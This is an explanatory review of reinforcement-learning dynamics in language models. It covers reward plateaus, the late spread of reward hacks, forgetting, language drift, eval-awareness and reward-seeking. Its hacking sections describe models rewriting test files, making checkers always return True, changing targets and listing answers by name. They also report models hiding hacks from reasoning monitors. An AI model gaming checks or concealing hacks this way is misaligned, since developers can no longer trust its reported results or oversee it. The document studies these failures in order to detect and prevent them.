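Ghosh and colleagues fitted this curve to GRPO runs on GSM8K, using two random seeds, groups of 4 and 16, and three models that had already been post-trained. It explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward in every case. The fits to held-out results were good with groups of 16 but mostly poor with groups of 4, where they explained only about 55% to 69% of the variation. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor fits to the small number of evaluations, one every 100 steps.

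A good fit doesn't establish the spring explanation, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can match most smooth rises to a plateau. Ghosh and colleagues say that the runs were heavily damped, but the fitted curve assumes much lighter damping. In their model, heavy damping ends the slow start almost immediately. A run could also start slowly because correct answers are scarce, which leaves few useful groups at first.

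An earlier scaling law, also from 2026 and discussed in *Predictable GRPO*, has no slow start:

$$R(t) = R_\infty\left(1 - e^{-t/M^{0.3}}\right)$$

Here M is the model's size. Under this law, a model ten times larger has a higher plateau and takes about twice as long to get equally close to it. Cui and colleagues likewise found that the constants in their entropy formula changed smoothly with model size, so they could use small models to predict a larger model's ceiling.

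All three curves have a single ceiling. They can help a developer plan how much computation to use, but they can't predict a second rise. In the three-pattern example, a fit to the first 100 steps would put the ceiling near 80%, ten points too low.

*Predictable GRPO* also includes four checks for problems that a reward curve can hide.

| Warning sign | Possible problem | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
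| Held-out reward lags behind training reward | Gains don't carry over to new problems | Clear lag in two of the three models with groups of four |
| Share of zero-variance groups rises | The reward signal is disappearing | Rose most in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat |
| Entropy falls while KL divergence rises | The model is settling on a few answers | Strongest in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat |
| Gradient norm or probability ratios grow without limit | Training is unstable | Not seen in any run |

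A lack of reward differences within groups probably didn't cause the plateau in these runs, because the fitted plateaus in training reward were about the same for groups of four and groups of 16. At a success rate of 80%, every answer gets the same reward in about 41% of groups of four, which leaves nothing to compare, but in only 3% of groups of 16. If these missing comparisons had limited the reward, the larger groups should have reached a higher plateau.

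Larger groups reduced the lag between training and held-out reward. Ghosh and colleagues treat this lag as a sign of reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting would produce it too.

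## Shortcuts that spread while true performance is flat

The strategy that slowly spreads and ends a reward plateau can be a shortcut. Reward then rises again while true performance stays flat or falls.

### Why a hack can spread late

In Geodesic's version of the small softmax model, the model can fail at a task, attempt it honestly, or use a hack that fools the checker. Failing earns 0, the hack always earns 1, and honest work earns 0.8 on average because it succeeds on 80% of tasks. As before, each option's score changes by its probability times its advantage. The table compares two possible points in training.

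| Probability of failing, honest work, hack | Average reward | Change in honest score | Change in hack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.082 | +0.065 | +0.009 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.02 | 0.796 | +0.0039 | +0.0041 |

When the model mostly fails, the honest answer's score grows about seven times faster than the hack's, because the model gives the honest answer nine times as often. Once the model is nearly always honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the honest answer's advantage is only 0.004, while the hack's is 0.204. The hack's score then grows slightly faster, even though the model gives the honest answer 48 times as often.

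With a step size of 1, a run that starts from the first row reaches an average reward of 0.78 in about 40 steps. The hack's share peaks at 2% around step 10, then shrinks to about 0.3% as honest work becomes more common. Reward stays within 0.02 of 0.8 for roughly 1,700 steps. Then the hack's share goes from 10% to 50% in about 35 steps. Reward rises to 0.9, but true performance, which counts only honest successes, falls to 0.4. A developer watching the reward curve would have seen no sign of this during the flat stretch.

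The delay depends on how likely the hack is at the start compared with the honest answer. If the two start out equally likely, the model learns the hack straight away and there is no honest plateau. The delay also depends on how often honest work succeeds. If it succeeded 95% of the time, the hack would have a quarter of the advantage and would take about four times as long to spread from the same small share.

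Sampling makes the timing less predictable. If 0.3% of answers used the hack, only about half of all batches of 256 answers would contain one. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some starting points that led to honest work under exact updates sometimes led to the hack instead, because the model happened to sample it early.

### Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which they could measure reward and true performance separately and exactly. The model must combine several numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. It receives solution.py, which contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and test.py, which contains the function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both files.

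The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. Training used the proxy reward and a small reward for formatting, and the researchers used the true reward only for measurement. They counted an answer as a hack if it earned the proxy reward but not the true one.

For example, one problem was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. One trained model wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which is 175, and changed the target to 175. Another replaced the checking function with one that always returned True.

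Khalifa and colleagues first ran RL directly on eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though they could have used the same loophole.

The researchers then added an SFT stage. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions for it, sometimes cheating when it couldn't find a real solution. They kept the 15,599 examples that passed the test. This is a common way to filter such data, but it can't remove hacks, because hacks also pass. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

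After SFT on this data, the six models that had resisted hacking still almost never hacked. During RL, hacking emerged in some of them within about 100 steps, though more slowly in the Qwen3 models. It peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B but stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the paper's only explanation is a guess that its earlier training differed in some relevant way.

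Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks in the SFT data, making sets of 2,000 examples each in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on each set. All three started hacking latest with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every set. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 40%. Both reached 45% to 52% with the other two sets.

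The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data did, yet it led Llama-3.2-3B to hack far more often. The sets differed in size, so the comparison with the original run isn't perfect.

The timing of hacking relative to true performance varied between models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which found the hack without SFT, hacking took off as the true reward levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which needed the contaminated examples to find it, the true reward fell as hacking began. Based on the small softmax model, the reason may be that SFT on hacks makes them more likely at the start of RL, so they can spread before true performance has reached its limit.

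The most informative run repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the hacks removed from the SFT data. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward levelled off at about 0.78. More than a fifth of the honest attempts received no reward, so hacking would have raised the reward considerably, but the model apparently tried it too rarely to learn it.

SFT also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on o4-mini's examples, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, changed the target.

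The habit partly carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and used GPT-5-nano to flag solutions that hard-coded the expected results. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 3% before training to 38% after SFT and RL.

### When honest reward is scarce

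*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested more directly whether models hack because they earn too little reward honestly. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though the prompt didn't suggest it.

In the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but seldom gained from it, because their own solutions failed the new checks. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly attempted real solutions, with little success. After that they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

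By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the tests. The hack had displaced honest problem-solving, since without access the model solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that never had access during training.

Wu and Tang then varied how much reward was available for honest solutions. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. In another experiment, they capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256 answers. Lower caps made both models return to hacking sooner.

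This is the best causal evidence that scarce reward for honest work encourages hacking. It doesn't show that a plateau encourages hacking, because the cap both lowers the reward for honest work and slows the model's improvement. The honest period also lasted only 15 steps, and most attempts in it failed. That is a poor match for a long plateau, even though the learning rate was more than 20 times the one in *Countdown-Code* and the step counts therefore aren't comparable.

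These models had to learn how to hack, and their first attempts at hacking received less reward than honest attempts did later. The worked example leaves this out because it assumes that the hack always works.

### A checker that accepts the wrong thing

A model can also exploit a checker without editing any files. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which the model reads descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. A shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name. A checker accepts both answers if it only tests whether they sort the given trains correctly.

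The researchers tested for the shortcut by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. An answer that lists the old names then fails, while a real rule still works because the colours and other properties haven't changed.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps, one with each checker. With the weak checker, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the checker differed, the weak checker caused the shortcut.

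This run comes closest to matching the three-phase picture, in which shortcuts spread because the model has stopped improving. But here the shortcut may have caused the plateau. A list of names earns full reward, so a model that uses one earns nothing extra for finding the rule.

Shortcuts were also much more common on hard puzzles. The published models tested used about 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the puzzles and nearly 460 on the harder half. GPT-5-nano produced almost three quarters of the total, so the pattern depends heavily on one model. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini showed it too, with 82 of its 83 shortcuts on the harder half. The much stronger GPT-5 used only four shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

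Longer RL may have had a similar effect. Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more RL, produced 13 in 1,000 puzzles. Its real accuracy was lower on the easier half and no higher on the harder half. But 13 is a small number, and this comparison has no repeated runs.

### Shortcuts in video questions

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) found a shortcut that spread early. He trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about videos, and tested it on questions about the order of events. He also asked each question with the video's frames shuffled, and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model wasn't using the order of events.

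The share of answers that did not change when the frame order changed stayed at 75% to 78% until about step 16, then rose to about 91% by around step 24. A second random seed gave nearly the same curve. Three quarters of the answers were already insensitive to frame order before the rise, so RL mostly strengthened an existing tendency. Xu instead interprets the rise as the sudden appearance of a shortcut.

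Xu also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an answer was correct but stayed the same after shuffling. Stronger penalties lowered both measures:

| Penalty strength | Unchanged answers, late in training | Accuracy, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu concludes that the penalty removes accuracy that came from the shortcut, but given the reward formula, some of the lost accuracy may be real ability. A correct, properly formatted answer normally earns 1. At a penalty strength of 1, it earns 0 if shuffling doesn't change it. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so it scores higher than a correct answer that shuffling doesn't change.

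The timing of the penalty seemed to matter. Xu added it, at strength 1, for 50 steps from three checkpoints. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the rise, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. The share was also about 15 points higher at the start of the later run, which explains part of the difference.

Another run fits poorly with the idea of a critical window. When the same penalty applied from the first step, the share still rose to 89% before falling to 67%. Each condition had only one run, so chance may explain the conflict. We can be more confident that this shortcut spread within the first 25 steps, without a long plateau first.

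### The easiest reward first

Shortcuts may also spread early because they are easier to learn. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, trained six models with a reward that accepted answers with or without written reasoning. Every model dropped the reasoning, which usually reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.5%, compared with 92.4% when the reward required reasoning.

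In a second experiment, the reward had three equally weighted parts, for three increasingly demanding formats. The easiest required only a box around the final answer, the next added answer tags, and the hardest added a separate reasoning section. The models mastered the easiest format within 200 to 300 steps, and only then made much progress on the next. The paper is inconsistent about the hardest format. According to its introduction, the models never learned it, but according to its results section, they learned it last.

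The design explains part of this order, since an answer in the hardest format also satisfies the two easier ones, so the models couldn't learn the hardest format first. Making the hardest format worth four times as much as the easiest didn't change which format the models learned first, but the two harder formats then improved together.

In a third experiment, Sanyal and colleagues removed the overlap by letting each answer earn the reward for only one format. Every run settled on the easiest format, and the rewards for the others did not change. They call this a preference for simplicity. The result can be explained without such a preference, because training in the small softmax model favours whichever of the equally rewarded answers starts out most common. The easiest format, a box without tags, was probably the one these models already used most.

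The order of learning still helps explain late shortcuts. Once a model reliably earns one part of the reward, its answers all score about the same on that part, so the updates depend on differences in the rest of the reward. If the model can no longer improve at the task itself, those differences may come mainly from a shortcut that exploits the reward.

The shortcut can also appear suddenly in the middle of a run. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' runs, KL divergence jumped at about step 600, and the reward then surged as answers became much shorter. A stronger KL penalty (β = 0.3 instead of 0.1) prevented this shortcut but also led to a lower reward.

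### Whether plateaus cause shortcuts

Shortcuts and plateaus can each occur without the other. The video model's shortcut strengthened within 25 steps. In two of the *Countdown-Code* models, true reward was falling rather than flat when hacking began. After clean SFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct levelled off at 0.78 and hardly ever used the loophole, although it was still open.

Limited ability explains the evidence better. When a model can't solve the remaining problems, its true performance levels off, and a hack gains the most on those same problems, so the plateau and the shortcut tend to appear together. This would explain why Phi-4-mini didn't hack when given easier problems, why shortcuts in the train puzzles were mostly on the hard ones, and why o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

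The plateau can still affect when a shortcut spreads. In the worked example, honest work stops becoming more likely once its reward is close to the average, which lets a rare hack catch up. A plateau also gives the model more time to sample the hack. It can help a shortcut spread only if the model sometimes tries the shortcut and the checker rewards it.

Limited ability alone isn't enough to make shortcuts spread either, as EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* illustrates. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their checkers, and put hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. It tried many forms of RL on Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8 and 14 billion parameter versions. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for hacks, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measured rate of hacking rose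 about a fifth as fast as the reward.

Whether the models hacked seems to have depended more on their inclination than on their skill. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen 3 used less than 5%.

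This agrees with *Countdown-Code*, where Qwen3-8B didn't hack under RL alone but did when RL followed SFT on data containing a few hacks. That SFT data showed the same hack that RL later rewarded, whereas EleutherAI tested whether models would use hacks that weren't in their SFT data. RL might also have produced more hacking in EleutherAI's models if it had run longer, since a hack in the worked example can stay below 1% for well over 1,000 steps before it takes over.

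### Measuring how often a model uses shortcuts

These conclusions depend on counting shortcuts correctly, which is hard outside tasks like *Countdown-Code*. EleutherAI counted a possible hack whenever a program passed the flawed checker but failed a secure one. Many of these programs were real attempts at the task, with bugs that the flawed checker's tests had missed. A gap between two checkers can therefore overstate hacking, even when it correctly shows that incorrect programs are being rewarded.

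Reading a model's written reasoning can miss hacks. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a case from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate the effect of training directly on the written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

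If hacking rose by the same 26%, from 100 cases to 126, the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have recorded an improvement. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

Monitors can miss shortcuts even without such pressure. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to look for shortcuts in the reasoning of two small Qwen models across six settings. In one setting, the training checker accepted either the right answer or any number divisible by 5. GPT-4o's F1 score ranged from 0.22 to 0.64 across the settings, where 1 would mean it caught every shortcut with no false alarms.

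To find out which answers used a shortcut, the researchers removed the loophole and graded the same answers again. If the shortcut was a hint in the question, they removed the hint and had the model answer again. This test needs no access to the model's reasoning, but it only works for known loopholes. For unknown ones, the researchers measured how early in its reasoning a model settles on its final answer, since models that take shortcuts tend to settle sooner. On Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the F1 score to between 0.63 and 0.91.

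## Drift in behaviour that the reward does not fix

Shortcuts spread because they earn reward, but RL can also change behaviour that does not affect the reward. For example, a checker that compares the model's final answer with the correct number, 14, does not directly reward or penalise the model's tone, the wording of its reasoning or its knowledge of chemistry. Any of these can drift while the reward curve looks normal.

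### Three ways to measure drift

The usual measure is KL divergence from the starting policy, which has two directions. With π₀ as the starting policy and π as the trained one, they are

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Suppose a model starts out using two routes equally often and ends up using one of them 99% of the time. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, KL(π₀‖π) is 1.61 and KL(π‖π₀) is 0.64. If the rarer route disappears completely, KL(π₀‖π) becomes infinite, while KL(π‖π₀) rises only to 0.69. KL(π₀‖π) is therefore very sensitive to lost behaviour. GRPO's penalty uses KL(π‖π₀), which is very sensitive to new behaviour instead.

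Researchers can also compare the weights of saved checkpoints to see how far and in which directions they moved. Weight changes don't closely match changes in behaviour, because a small weight change can greatly alter one habit and a large one can leave most answers as they were.

The most direct way to measure this drift is to give every checkpoint the same prompts and count how often a particular trait appears, such as refusals or claims to have feelings. This shows changes only in traits that someone thought to count.

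### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning damage abilities outside the training task. They took post-trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each one on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number game. The SFT examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After training, they tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points.

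| Model and training task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

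SFT taught instruction following better than RL, but it caused more forgetting in every comparison. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown. After RL on the same task, it was 42.0%. With smaller learning rates, SFT caused less forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same score on the training task, even with more epochs.

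Judging by their objectives alone, RL seems more likely than SFT to make a model lose behaviours. SFT minimises KL(π*‖π), where π is the model and π* is the best possible policy, so it penalises the model heavily for leaving out anything that π* does. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), which lets the model settle on one part of π* and drop the rest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the difference to where the samples come from, which is the target distribution in SFT and the model itself in RL.

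Chen and colleagues explain the contradiction with a simulation of bell curves on a line. The target distribution has an old hump centred on −3, which represents existing knowledge and holds three quarters of the probability, and a new hump centred on 3.5, which represents the new task and holds the rest. They trained the policy until its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old hump it had lost.

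A policy with a single hump has to leave its old position to reach the new task. It lost 0.70 of its overlap under the RL objective and 0.64 under the SFT objective, as the textbook argument predicts. The result reversed when the policy had two humps, a large one near the old knowledge and a small one at 0.5. RL moved the small hump to 3.5 and left the large one in place. Under SFT, the examples at 3.5 were initially far from anything the policy produced, so training first stretched the small hump towards them and then took probability from the large one, which reduced the overlap by 0.12. A language model has many separate ways of responding, so it probably resembles the policy with two humps more closely.

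The simulation is limited because its SFT examples come only from the new hump, while its RL target seems to include the old one, which would directly reward RL for preserving it. RL also began to cause forgetting when the small hump started four to six units from its target instead of three. Chen and colleagues offer the simulation as intuition and say that the theory still needs work.

Their experiments on language models are stronger evidence that the freshness of the data matters. Models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without a KL penalty as with one, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't compare each reward with a group average, learned less but also forgot little. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting. SFT on new answers collected from the current model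 at the start of each epoch matched SFT's usual score on the training task, with little or no forgetting. A developer may therefore get much of RL's benefit without sampling at every step.

### Staying close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that RL forgets less than SFT because, among the many policies that solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the starting model. They used both methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method, with no KL penalty. At the same score on the new task, RL kept the old abilities nearly intact and SFT did not. The difference was largest in mathematics.

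To study the cause, they built a task small enough to train to convergence. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 4, every even digit is correct. Suppose the network initially outputs 4 with probability 50%, 6 with 20%, 8 with 10%, and an odd digit otherwise. One policy that is always correct drops the odd digits and keeps the even ones in proportion, at 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. Its divergence from the starting policy, KL(π‖π₀), is 0.22. Another always outputs 8 and has a divergence of 2.30. SFT may teach either policy, depending on the labels.

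The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of this it forgot. KL(π₀‖π) on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. When they ran SFT on labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than under RL. The small softmax model may explain why RL did not do as well. Plain policy gradients favour whichever correct answer is already most likely, so they might drift towards always answering 4, which would give a divergence of 0.69.

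The link between KL divergence and forgetting is looser in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 in Chen and colleagues'. RL always had the lower divergence for a given model and task, but the amount of forgetting at a given divergence varied across models and tasks. Llama-3.2-1B reached a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown with no loss of other abilities, while Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to general knowledge questions and lost 14.0 points. KL divergence is useful for comparing runs on one task, but there is no general level at which forgetting begins.

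RL also does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. In the card-game experiments, GRPO without SFT seriously damaged Qwen's abilities. The comparisons by Chen and colleagues cover two epochs of training on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and much longer runs leave more time for damage.

### Where the weights move

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the size, sparsity or rank of the weight changes predicted forgetting, and none did consistently. The direction of the changes may be more informative. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RLVR largely avoids a weight matrix's principal directions, the singular vectors with the largest singular values, while SFT tends to alter them. If those directions carry much of what the model learned in pre-training, this would help explain why RL disturbs less of it. The finding also fits the card-game experiments, in which RL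 left the singular vectors that SFT had rotated about as far from their original positions as they were before RL.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one direction in each weight matrix accounts for most of the useful change, and that the weights move along it almost linearly during training. This makes it possible to estimate later checkpoints from early ones.

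Behaviour can change suddenly even when the weights move in a straight line. Suppose the log-odds of a habit rise steadily by 1 every 100 steps, starting from −5. The habit's rate goes from 0.7% to 27% in the first 400 steps, then from 27% to 73% in the next 200, although there is no turning point in the weights.

### Language drift

Reasoning models sometimes write in ways that people struggle to follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether RLVR itself can cause this, and whether developers can prevent it without giving up reward. They treat a model as a distribution over pairs of reasoning z and answer y, and define its language drift as its average divergence from human language:

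$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)\right]$$

P^HL is the unknown distribution of what people would write in response to prompt x. The reward depends only on the final answer.

The first theorem is that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer but precedes it with the reasoning people would be least likely to write. Mixing more of this model into the starting one never lowers the reward but increases the drift without limit. The second theorem is that drift under SFT has a limit, because a model can't keep reducing its SFT loss while giving almost no probability to text in the training distribution. This second proof assumes that the distribution gives every possible text some probability.

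Neither theorem gives an estimate of how much drift to expect. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models with non-decreasing reward as an RL run, including sequences that no optimizer would follow, and they acknowledge that a particular SFT run may drift more than an RL run. The limit for SFT can also be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the SFT distribution. If each token in a 100-token text is half as likely in the SFT distribution as in human language, that ratio is about 10³⁰.

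The claimed conflict between readable reasoning and reward is based on the third theorem. Under this theorem, a higher cap on language drift always allows a higher maximum reward. The best policy assigns zero probability to wrong answers, which people sometimes give, so its divergence from human language is infinite. Any finite cap therefore lowers the maximum reward.

This argument depends on the model abandoning wrong answers, and it would hold even if every line of its reasoning were perfectly clear. Suppose people answer 2 + 2 × 6 correctly 90% of the time and otherwise say 16. A model reasons exactly as people do when they reach the same answer, but it makes fewer mistakes:

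| Model's accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | infinite |

The model's text is as readable in the last row as in the first, and with a cap of 0.60 it would lose one answer in 10,000. The drift is also infinite in only one direction of the divergence. Measured as KL(π‖P^HL), the perfect model's drift is 0.11, so it would lose no answers under a cap above that level.

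Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept the usual human reasoning but gave the right answer would have to be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead use sound reasoning that people would understand but seldom think of. The definition also counts this as language drift, because it can't distinguish an improvement in the mathematics from prose that has become stranger.

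### Experiments on readability

Sullivan and Koller tested a narrower hypothesis, that language drifts when a model has to learn something new through RL. They trained three small base models on GSM8K with either SFT or *DAPO*'s version of GRPO, and repeated each run with five seeds. They applied RL directly to the base models, so the results are only indirect evidence about RL after SFT.

The readability test cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then tried to guess the answer that the model writing the reasoning would give, without seeing the question. In a second test, the readers were models trained like the writer but with different seeds. The table compares the best checkpoints. A negative number means the readers followed the RL model's reasoning less well than the SFT model's.

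| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RL / after SFT | Readability to outside models | Readability to other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% / 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% / 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% / 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the base models kept generating new questions after answering. Qwen mostly had to learn to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow under RL than under SFT. The differences were nearly the same between checkpoints with similar accuracy, so SFT's higher accuracy doesn't explain them.

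The changes were mild. One RL-trained Llama labelled a $100 grooming bill as the total cost of the dog. Another answer began by stating that the shoes for John's three children "are 2 pairs of shoes for each of his 3 children". Readers can still understand both answers, unlike the gibberish that testers have found in some leading models' reasoning.

Three models are also too few to be sure that novelty made the difference, especially since Qwen comes from a different family and was far better at the task from the start. The test may partly measure how early a writer commits to a calculation, and the RL models' habit of restating the facts would delay that. There is also a simpler explanation for the difference between seeds: all the SFT runs learned a common style by imitating the same human solutions, whereas the RL runs had no common style to learn.

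Sullivan and Koller didn't test the claimed conflict with reward experimentally, but they cite two findings from other work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and performed worse when its developers penalised this. In another study, removing illegible passages from leading models' reasoning lowered performance. If those passages help a model reach the right answer, RL would tend to reinforce them, and removing them would hurt performance. Researchers would have to run experiments like these on each model to find out which odd wording helps and which could be removed without loss.

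### How traits change without a reward for them

A trait can become more common because it correlates with correct answers. Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt begin by restating the question, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the others. Restating the question may not help; the model may just do it more often when it uses a method it knows well. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the restatements get an average advantage of about +0.10 and the other openings get about −0.10. Training therefore makes restating more common, even though the reward does not directly depend on it.

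Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that they verified it across different models and RL pipelines. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause as well as the behaviour.

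Chance matters more when the reward only loosely defines a good answer. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model set its own reward, from 0 to 9, for answers to questions mostly about itself. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. After 600 steps, some of the trained models claimed human feelings, one group wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another called their own answers perfect. Before this training, the model had always denied having feelings, though many of the trained models said yes to almost any question. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a reward that the model sets for itself is an extreme case, but the results show how far runs can diverge when the reward leaves most of the behaviour open.

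The same thing can happen on a smaller scale under ordinary rewards. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often a model writes that it is probably being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual. The rate was about 1% during pre-training and rose substantially during SFT. It fell sharply during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during RLVR. They also cite a comparison in which Olmo 3.1 32B, which had about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data than Olmo 3 32B, mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. The small rise in shortcuts on the train puzzles also followed this extra training, but it was a single run, so neither change is certain to recur.

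### Reward-seeking

More worryingly, RL may teach a model to work out what the grader will reward and do that, regardless of what anyone else has asked for. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for a good grade usually behaves like one that simply does the task well.

OpenAI tries to find out whether a model follows the grader's preference or another authority's. It trains the model on invented documents which say that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, but that the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation favours ordinary loops. It then checks which of the two the model uses in its code. The documents include a second authority because mentioning list comprehensions might by itself make the model use them more.

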